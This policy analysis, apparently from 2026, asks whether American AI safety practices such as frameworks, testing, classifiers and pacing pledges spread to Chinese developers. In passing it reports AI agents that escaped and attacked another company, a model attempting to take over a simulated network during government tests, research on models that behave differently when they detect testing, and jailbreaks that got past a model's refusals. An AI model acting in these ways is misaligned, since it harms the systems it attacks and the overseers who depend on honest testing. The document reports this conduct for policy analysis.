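Foreign law is more likely to influence companies with offices, staff and customers abroad. ByteDance has enormous revenue and is recruiting safety researchers in San Jose. It also keeps its main models closed, so it has to run them for foreign users itself. If it trains a model above California's threshold, the state's attorney general could demand that it publish a safety framework, just as with Anthropic or OpenAI.

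## What keeps American safety practices from spreading to Chinese companies?

Open weights and different views about risk probably do more than money or hostility to keep American safety practices from spreading to Chinese companies. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor the people who download them or filter what their copies write, so some of Anthropic's main safeguards are of limited use to it. Many people in Chinese AI also seem to see severe risks as the government's business, or as something American companies will run into first. Chip shortages and resentment of Anthropic also contribute, but they haven't stopped Chinese companies from borrowing American methods. No regulator can require the same precautions of companies in both countries.

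### Open weights

A company that runs its own model can block a question, close an account or take the model offline at any time. Once it has published the weights, it has to rely mostly on the safeguards it built in before release.

| Practice | On the developer's own service | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a safety framework or system card | Works | Works |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Works | Works, and matters more because the developer can't recall the model |
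| Staged release | Works | Works only until the developer publishes the weights |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Works unless someone retrains the model on that material |
| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works until a user removes the training |
| Screening requests and answers | Works | Works only if whoever runs the copy adds a filter |
| Watching for misuse and banning users | Works | Doesn't work for the developer |
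| Fixing or withdrawing a faulty model | Works | Doesn't reach existing copies |

Open weights are a reason to test more, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. They therefore don't explain why no Chinese company has published a safety framework, or why DeepSeek reports no biological tests.

A newer idea is to remove the danger before publishing a model. The Shanghai proposal, for example, would confine hazardous skills to components that a developer could switch off. Many large models already contain such components, called experts, and use only a few of them for any given word. If retraining does not restore the hazardous skills, a company could publish a useful model without its most dangerous parts.

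Chinese regulators defend openness differently, by regulating the service a company offers to the public rather than the underlying model. Nathan Labenz of Cognitive Revolution thinks this approach has some merit because the largest models have around a trillion parameters, too many for someone in a mental health crisis to run on a laptop. The business that hosts the model can add filters and cut users off.

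Containing a model after its release is easier inside China than elsewhere. Labenz found that officials and researchers believed they could still do it by pressing cloud companies to drop the model and tracing unregistered operators through their electricity use. "Well, the Chinese internet does forget," he says. No other government has that much control, so a release that China could partly reverse at home is permanent elsewhere.

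Chinese companies may also change how they release weights. In May 2026 Anthropic thought that Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models private, and Alibaba had recently done so with the strongest Qwen 3.6 model. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Like Moonshot, Alibaba now wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host its models. A developer that can require hosts to pay could also require them to screen dangerous requests. This requirement would cover legitimate businesses but not a criminal running a private copy.

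### Scarce chips and low prices

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and they need it for training models and serving customers as well as for testing. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs say the shortage is one of their main constraints. One of them, at a large cloud company, said supplying restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

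The shortage is likely to get worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese developers also charge less than their American competitors, which leaves them less money for staff who don't bring in customers.

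But many safety tests need very little computing power. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the British and American test in which Kimi K3 made ten attempts to take over a simulated network. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, which are words or word fragments, so the whole test used at most a billion. A rough comparison with the cost of training is

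testing ÷ training ≈ 2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, T is the number of tokens in the test and D is the number in the training data. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reported for V3, the test would take about 1/44,000 of the computation used for training. Long tasks cost more than this formula suggests, but a developer could probably run a hundred such tests for around 1 percent of its training computation.

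Expert reviews and laboratory trials cost more and take longer. Anthropic used 11 outside specialists to examine one model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, and a proper laboratory trial can take longer than the time between model releases. Filters are a continuing expense because they use chips whenever customers use the service. That is a burden for a company like Moonshot, which had to turn away subscribers because it lacked capacity.

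Cost may explain why a Chinese start-up has weaker filters and runs no laboratory trials, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai doesn't share the results of tests it has already run. It also doesn't explain why Alibaba, which is far richer than Z.ai, did no better in the AI Safety Index.

### Can an adversary set an example?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. In its May policy paper it called the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and suggested that Congress clarify that it is illegal. To support the accusation, it cited an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares labs from building their own data pipelines.

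The US government then made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. On 8 September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "malicious campaigns" and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

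Four days later Amodei published the essay in which he called for a slowdown and an end to chip sales to China. He also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. He wrote that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI. Stan points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post like White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who has worked with Amodei, told Global Times that companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic and their valuations rise. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and chose experts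 who agreed with its line, but some Americans had the same suspicion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu was much harsher in the blog post that went viral that month. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang reports that online commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek didn't endorse the post, but as of 18 September it hadn't asked him to take it down.

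Some of the hostility comes from misreading Amodei's motives. In Seoul that summer, Zhang explained Amodei's views to a Chinese man who was attending a machine learning conference and works closely with researchers. The man was baffled that Amodei might support export controls simply because he believes in democracy and expects AI to make countries much more powerful. According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China and often miss that Americans hold their beliefs sincerely and disagree with one another.

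Even Anthropic's caution can look threatening from China. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. The restricted release could look responsible to Americans because American defenders got the model first.

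Hostility hasn't stopped some Chinese companies from learning from Anthropic. Alibaba's Qwen team cited Anthropic's research in the same month that Anthropic published its case for tighter chip controls. Six months after the February accusation, Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 much as Anthropic had staged that of Mythos Preview. ByteDance announced its alignment department in October, while people were still angry about Amodei's essay. Hostility seems to affect what Chinese companies say about Anthropic more than which of its methods they use.

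Distrust of a rival's motives probably matters more for safety commitments than for techniques. A company can try a technique without caring why its rival published it. But before it agrees to hold back a model, it has to believe that the rival isn't using safety to get further ahead, and Amodei had said openly that he wanted a larger American lead.

### Does a distilled model inherit safe behaviour?

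If Chinese companies train on Claude's answers, their models might pick up some of its caution. If Claude refuses some of a developer's prompts and the developer keeps those refusals in the training data, the new model will learn to refuse similar requests. But a developer that wants coding skill has little reason to ask Claude about nerve agents. It may also discard refusals, since they teach the model nothing about coding.

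Classifiers don't transfer, because they are separate from the model. A Chinese developer that wants them has to build its own.

Tests of Chinese models fit this account but don't prove it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, refused FAR.AI's direct requests but complied when jailbroken. It might behave this way because it copied Claude's refusals without Anthropic's other defences, or because DeepSeek gave it ordinary, inexpensive safety training.

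Much of the protection on American models is in the surrounding system, where distillation can't copy it. The US government says that Moonshot distilled Fable to improve Kimi K3, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the American models that the British and American institutes tested with system-level safeguards switched off also carried out attacks, so K3's behavior doesn't show that distillation removed safeguards from the model itself.

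Those safeguards may still limit what a distilled model learns. The Decoder suggests that K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general work because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot couldn't have collected many answers to them. This is the outlet's hypothesis, not a finding of the institutes. Even if it is right, the effect may not last. Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on one hacking test in two months by giving it more practice and rewarding success.

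Distillation is an unreliable way to spread safety because it copies what the developer asks the original model for, and the developers accused of it mostly wanted useful skills.

### Different beliefs about danger

Liu Shengyu believes AI will become extremely capable. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at this within six months to a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with much weaker versions.

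Someone with that fear considers a restricted model dangerous and an open release a precaution. More evidence that AI is powerful won't bring them closer to Anthropic's position, and may move them further from it.

Other Chinese researchers are less personally concerned about extreme AI risks than many Americans are. Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues discussed over lunch how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The colleagues also didn't read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about AI escaping human control, because it was "too political".

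Being behind also makes it easier to put off precautions. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would probably be the first to encounter any extraordinary danger. Webster thinks Chinese officials may be counting on that to give them time to block a release, or to require specific fixes once they see how the United States responds. This plan would give China good reason to watch American companies closely, but little reason to match their precautions in advance. It could fail, because a danger may become obvious only after a Chinese company has published its model's weights.

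Another possible obstacle is that Chinese companies and their government both regard setting standards as the government's responsibility, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. This is Labenz's best guess about why Chinese companies broke their Seoul promises, and it fits their habit of doing what regulators ask and little more. The government has sometimes put regulation ahead of speed, as in 2023, when it delayed the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while it wrote its rules.

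These beliefs are already changing. Anthropic, which has no reason to flatter Chinese labs, acknowledges that a growing number of researchers at those labs worry about safety. Labenz thinks Xi Jinping took loss of control more seriously in his July speech than any prominent American politician has in public remarks. Chinese academics study self-replication, deception and models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. ByteDance's plan to hire alignment researchers is the clearest sign that this concern is spreading among Chinese companies.

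### Companies outside the rivalry lag too

xAI and Mistral are on the American side of the rivalry between the United States and China, yet both got failing grades in the AI Safety Index. The rivalry therefore probably didn't cause most of the safety gap.

Mistral is French, so American chip controls on China don't affect it and it has no comparable quarrel with Anthropic. It still hasn't published a framework or safety tests for its main model. Like the Chinese start-ups, it publishes its weights, has less money than the American leaders and trails them in ability. Those similarities probably explain the lack of safety publications better than nationality does.

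But these factors can't explain why xAI takes fewer precautions than Anthropic. xAI keeps its best models private, can buy American chips, and hires from the same pool of researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that its leaders care less about these precautions. If an American company can observe Anthropic closely and still not match it, the race to the top is fairly weak even within the United States.

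Tests of the models show the same pattern. Labenz says that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the reported American advantage over China in safety. He relies partly on Concordia AI's monitoring site, which compares the abilities and safety of 47 models, and partly on jailbreak research by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Both sources show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to misuse, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then by Chinese models.

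Chinese models still trail even the weaker American ones on safety. xAI has also published a framework and tested for several dangers, which is more than DeepSeek or Alibaba has done. Something about China does seem to affect whether companies publish frameworks, because companies in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates kept the promise to do so that all three Chinese signatories broke. The deadline for that promise passed a year before Anthropic's February 2026 accusations, so that dispute can't be why the Chinese companies broke it. Labenz's explanation, that Chinese companies leave standards to the government, fits the timing better.

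This is a rough test because it compares only two companies. It suggests that national rivalry explains less than half of the gap, and that open weights, money and the priorities of a company's leaders explain more.

### Contact through research

Scientific papers cross the border most easily, because nobody has to negotiate or admit to following a rival. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the senior author of a 2025 paper whose opening paragraph cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a largely Western research agenda. Another Chinese paper, *Evaluation Faking*, examines whether models notice when they are being tested, a question that Anthropic also studies.

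Researchers also meet in person. Speakers at the launch of Tsinghua's AI safety hub said they wanted it to be like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where safety researchers work together. These contacts do not depend much on Anthropic's reputation.

American and Chinese experts have also been meeting unofficially for years. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass draw on seven years of one such dialogue, about AI and national security, to describe shared concerns over AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats. Such meetings can continue when governments aren't speaking, but the participants can't commit a company to anything.

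### The 2026 government talks

The two governments had held official talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says those talks did not continue after the change of American administration, mainly because they were run by general diplomats instead of institutions with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

The new talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

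Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, described a more ambitious agenda on 10 November. He expected the countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could bring American testing methods to Chinese regulators, who can require companies to use them. It would bypass most of the obstacles that companies face, but the methods would spread through diplomacy and regulation rather than a race to the top.

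Talks between the two governments have produced modest results so far. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the summit, Trump also opposed global rules that might stifle AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

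The incident channel may be easier to set up than a system for sharing tests. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the channel doesn't require the countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

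Asia Society sees a deeper problem in both countries: officials with authority over advanced models lack the expertise to test them, and the people who can test them mostly have no such authority. CAISI has the most testing experience in the US government but can't stop a release. China has several capable testing bodies but hasn't clearly put any of them in charge.

Lim and Kok point out that companies are also missing from the talks. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage whatever their governments agree to.

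Biological, nuclear and radiological weapons may be the best subject for the US and China to discuss first. Asia Society argues that neither government wants such knowledge to reach other countries or terrorists, whereas talks about hacking quickly run into accusations of spying and distillation. The classifiers that Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built to detect dangerous nuclear requests could be shared, and the two are already passing the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

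## Does competition with China weaken the American example?

Competition with China weakens the American example, but probably less than competition among American companies does. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it blamed other AI developers' behavior without naming a country. China matters more in Dario Amodei's autumn proposals for slowing AI down, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allows. No Chinese AI company seems to have publicly answered those proposals.

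### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause. GovAI explains that version 3.0 divides these commitments in two. Anthropic will keep some whatever its rivals do, such as its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The rest are now "industry-wide recommendations", which it will promote but doesn't promise to follow alone.

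The recommendations include some of the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. It also added public Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals.

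Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a precaution works if every company takes it but mostly hurts one that takes it alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet, so it changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, not because a Chinese or American company had overtaken one that paused.

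According to GovAI, the first version of the old policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have loosened its restrictions in response to a careless Chinese lab well before 2026.

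Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if a rival did less. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. A Chinese developer with poor safeguards used to give Anthropic a possible reason to do less, and can now keep it from having to do more.

### Do Chinese companies count as competitors?

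The promises that depend on competitors are in Appendix A of the RSP. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the appendix names no country and doesn't define "competitor". On an ordinary reading, DeepSeek or Moonshot counts as a competitor once its models are good enough.

Two of the three promises apply only to "highly capable" models. A model meets that standard if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

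| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a Chinese company could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead | A Chinese developer close behind would end the promise |
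| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | One Chinese developer that can't make the argument would keep the promise from applying |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | A Chinese safeguard would count as much as an American one |

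The first promise depends on the word "soon," which Anthropic doesn't define. If six months counts as soon, the best Chinese developers could already be close enough to release Anthropic from the promise. But an American rival would usually do so first, because OpenAI's best model is much closer to Anthropic's than any Chinese model is.

Chinese companies' secrecy is a bigger problem for the second promise. Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, and the leading Chinese companies publish no safety frameworks and few safety tests. Even if Moonshot had excellent internal safeguards, Anthropic might not be able to tell. xAI's limited safety testing could cause the same problem.

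The third promise commits Anthropic in writing to a small race to the top, which could work in either direction between the United States and China. If Alibaba invented a better way to prevent jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to try to match it. GovAI welcomed this promise and hoped other companies would copy it.

Anthropic has kept a lot of discretion. It will use its best judgment when it lacks information about competitors, and in April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. It can still act cautiously, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to.

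Rivalry with China also raises one standard in the RSP. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most powerful models defend them against the strongest likely attackers that are outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by each other. As long as Chinese developers and their government remain outside it, American companies have a reason to invest in better security. But this is one of the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own.

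### Other companies' retreats and Anthropic's defence

Anthropic has backed away from pausing, and the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges. These four companies had the highest overall grades in the Index, so the retreat came from companies that set the American example.

GovAI worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse, partly because so many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Those companies may weaken theirs too, without adding anything like Risk Reports. GovAI also thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. Reporting an unacceptable risk while defending a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

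Chinese companies have no safety frameworks of their own to weaken. But Z.ai, which promised in Seoul to write one, could now point out that the company that invented such frameworks has abandoned the hardest part. There is no sign that Z.ai or any other Chinese developer has made this argument.

Anthropic argues that an honest account of what it will do is worth more than a promise it can't keep alone. GovAI largely agrees, although it first reacted negatively to the rewritten policy. It reasons that under the old policy, if Anthropic had developed a dangerous model before the safeguards were ready, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and argued that its model added little to the existing danger. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or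 a pause.

This is a good reason to drop a promise that nobody would keep, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic replaced it with so few firm ones. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would depend on what OpenAI or DeepSeek does. GovAI also thought that a company worried about collective action should campaign harder for regulation, which Amodei did later in the year.

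### How far does Amodei think democracies can slow down?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but by 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models. He also worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

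According to Bauschard, however, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei believes those projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily.

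He combined the slowdown with controls on chips and, as Stan reports, on chipmaking equipment, because a wider American lead would leave more room to slow down.

Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he also puts the usual American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. By his own rule, American companies can't yet take that much time unless chip controls widen the lead or China agrees to slow down too.

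Bauschard questions whether a single "lead" exists. The United States might have the best model while China has better robots or uses AI in more factories, so the time available for a slowdown would depend on which advantage people measured. He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes governments will still be able to control it as a weapon.

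Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the limit leaves far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

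Amodei expects China to use an American pause to catch up, while Lifland hopes a pause would make a deal more likely. Neither has much evidence, because no American pause has been long enough to test how China would react.

### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

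If "a few months" means three, Anthropic's six-week delay gave up almost half of a typical lead over its American rivals. The same six weeks is only 12 to 23 percent of the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead over Chinese models. By these figures, the delay was much riskier for Anthropic's position against OpenAI than for America's position against China.

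The delay also complicates Anthropic's argument from February. The company said then that it couldn't promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, but nine months later it held back without waiting for them. The two positions are compatible, since a company gives up much less in a short delay than in an open-ended pause. Still, Anthropic could probably have kept a promise to make short delays.

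Anthropic is also trying out a rule it wants governments to adopt. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) describes this as a voluntary version of one of five principles Amodei proposed for legislation. The other four would require companies to assess the risks of models they use internally, submit to outside testing, allow embedded evaluators, and hold back models that became too capable for their safeguards. A government agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

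Other American companies moved in the same direction. The heads of OpenAI and xAI had welcomed the September essay, and Google DeepMind's head did so the same day, according to Parekh's earlier *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). The head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had objected to a slowdown two days before the essay. In November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes and disclosed that in September the company had paused training of its most capable models.

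This looks more like a race to the top than the retreats earlier in the year did, but Anthropic may not have started it. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns at least six days before Amodei's first essay appeared. The companies may instead have all become more cautious at once because they had just watched AI agents escape and attack another company.

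### What do these plans ask of Chinese companies?

Amodei asks almost nothing of Chinese companies directly, because his plan leaves China to negotiations between governments. Parekh notes that Amodei intends his five legal principles for countries outside the United States too, so Beijing could adopt them without any Chinese developer having to act first.

The chip controls would apply to a Chinese company whether it slowed down or not, so they give it no reason to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei again supported holding China back in November, when he backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A developer such as Moonshot could respond to Anthropic's six-week delay by delaying its own next model, or it could use the time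 to catch up.

The closest thing to a reply from a Chinese company is a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, published the day after the first essay, but Liu was speaking for himself. ByteDance created its alignment department in October and Moonshot tightened its rules on hacking the same month, but neither company is known to have done so because of Amodei.

Others in China responded more readily. Beijing rejected the September essay, and Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the calls for a slowdown to American companies' desire to keep their market dominance. The newspaper pointed out that these companies were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares. The paper is state-run and has an obvious view of the dispute, but its complaint is reasonable. Before the delay in November, Chinese readers had seen Anthropic talk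 about slowing down more than they had seen it slow down.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Chinese experts responded to the renewed calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He thought regulation should make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back. His position rules out a slowdown but not safety tests, filters or interpretability research. Gao doesn't run a company that competes with Anthropic, so he can't speak for Anthropic's competitors.

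### Which competition do American companies blame?

Anthropic has given different answers in different documents. In the RSP, it blames AI developers in general. In his September essay, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and cites China to explain why the slowdown must have a limit. In November, he argued against stopping or pausing AI altogether, partly because democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

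Anthropic comes closest to blaming China for weaker safety in its May policy paper, *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which warns that a close race would make developers hurry. But that is a prediction about what would happen if the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed, and Anthropic cites no case of an American company skipping a safety test because of a Chinese model.

American rivals seem to be the main pressure on Anthropic for now. If Chinese developers stopped work tomorrow, OpenAI would still be right behind Anthropic, and Anthropic's February argument against pausing alone would be almost as strong. If its American rivals stopped instead, Anthropic would have months before a Chinese company caught up, and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead would be much more likely to apply.

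American law could reduce that pressure by requiring the same precautions of every American company, as Amodei proposes. Competition from China would then become the main limit on how far those companies could slow down. But US legislators might cite China as a reason not to pass such a law, so Chinese competition could weaken the American example even while Chinese models are behind.

Amodei concedes in a footnote to the November essay that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully than for the leader. Mowshowitz thinks this concession weakens the case for racing, since Anthropic's push to build more capable models encourages its rivals to do the same. Chinese companies have followed that push much more closely than they have followed Anthropic's safety policies.
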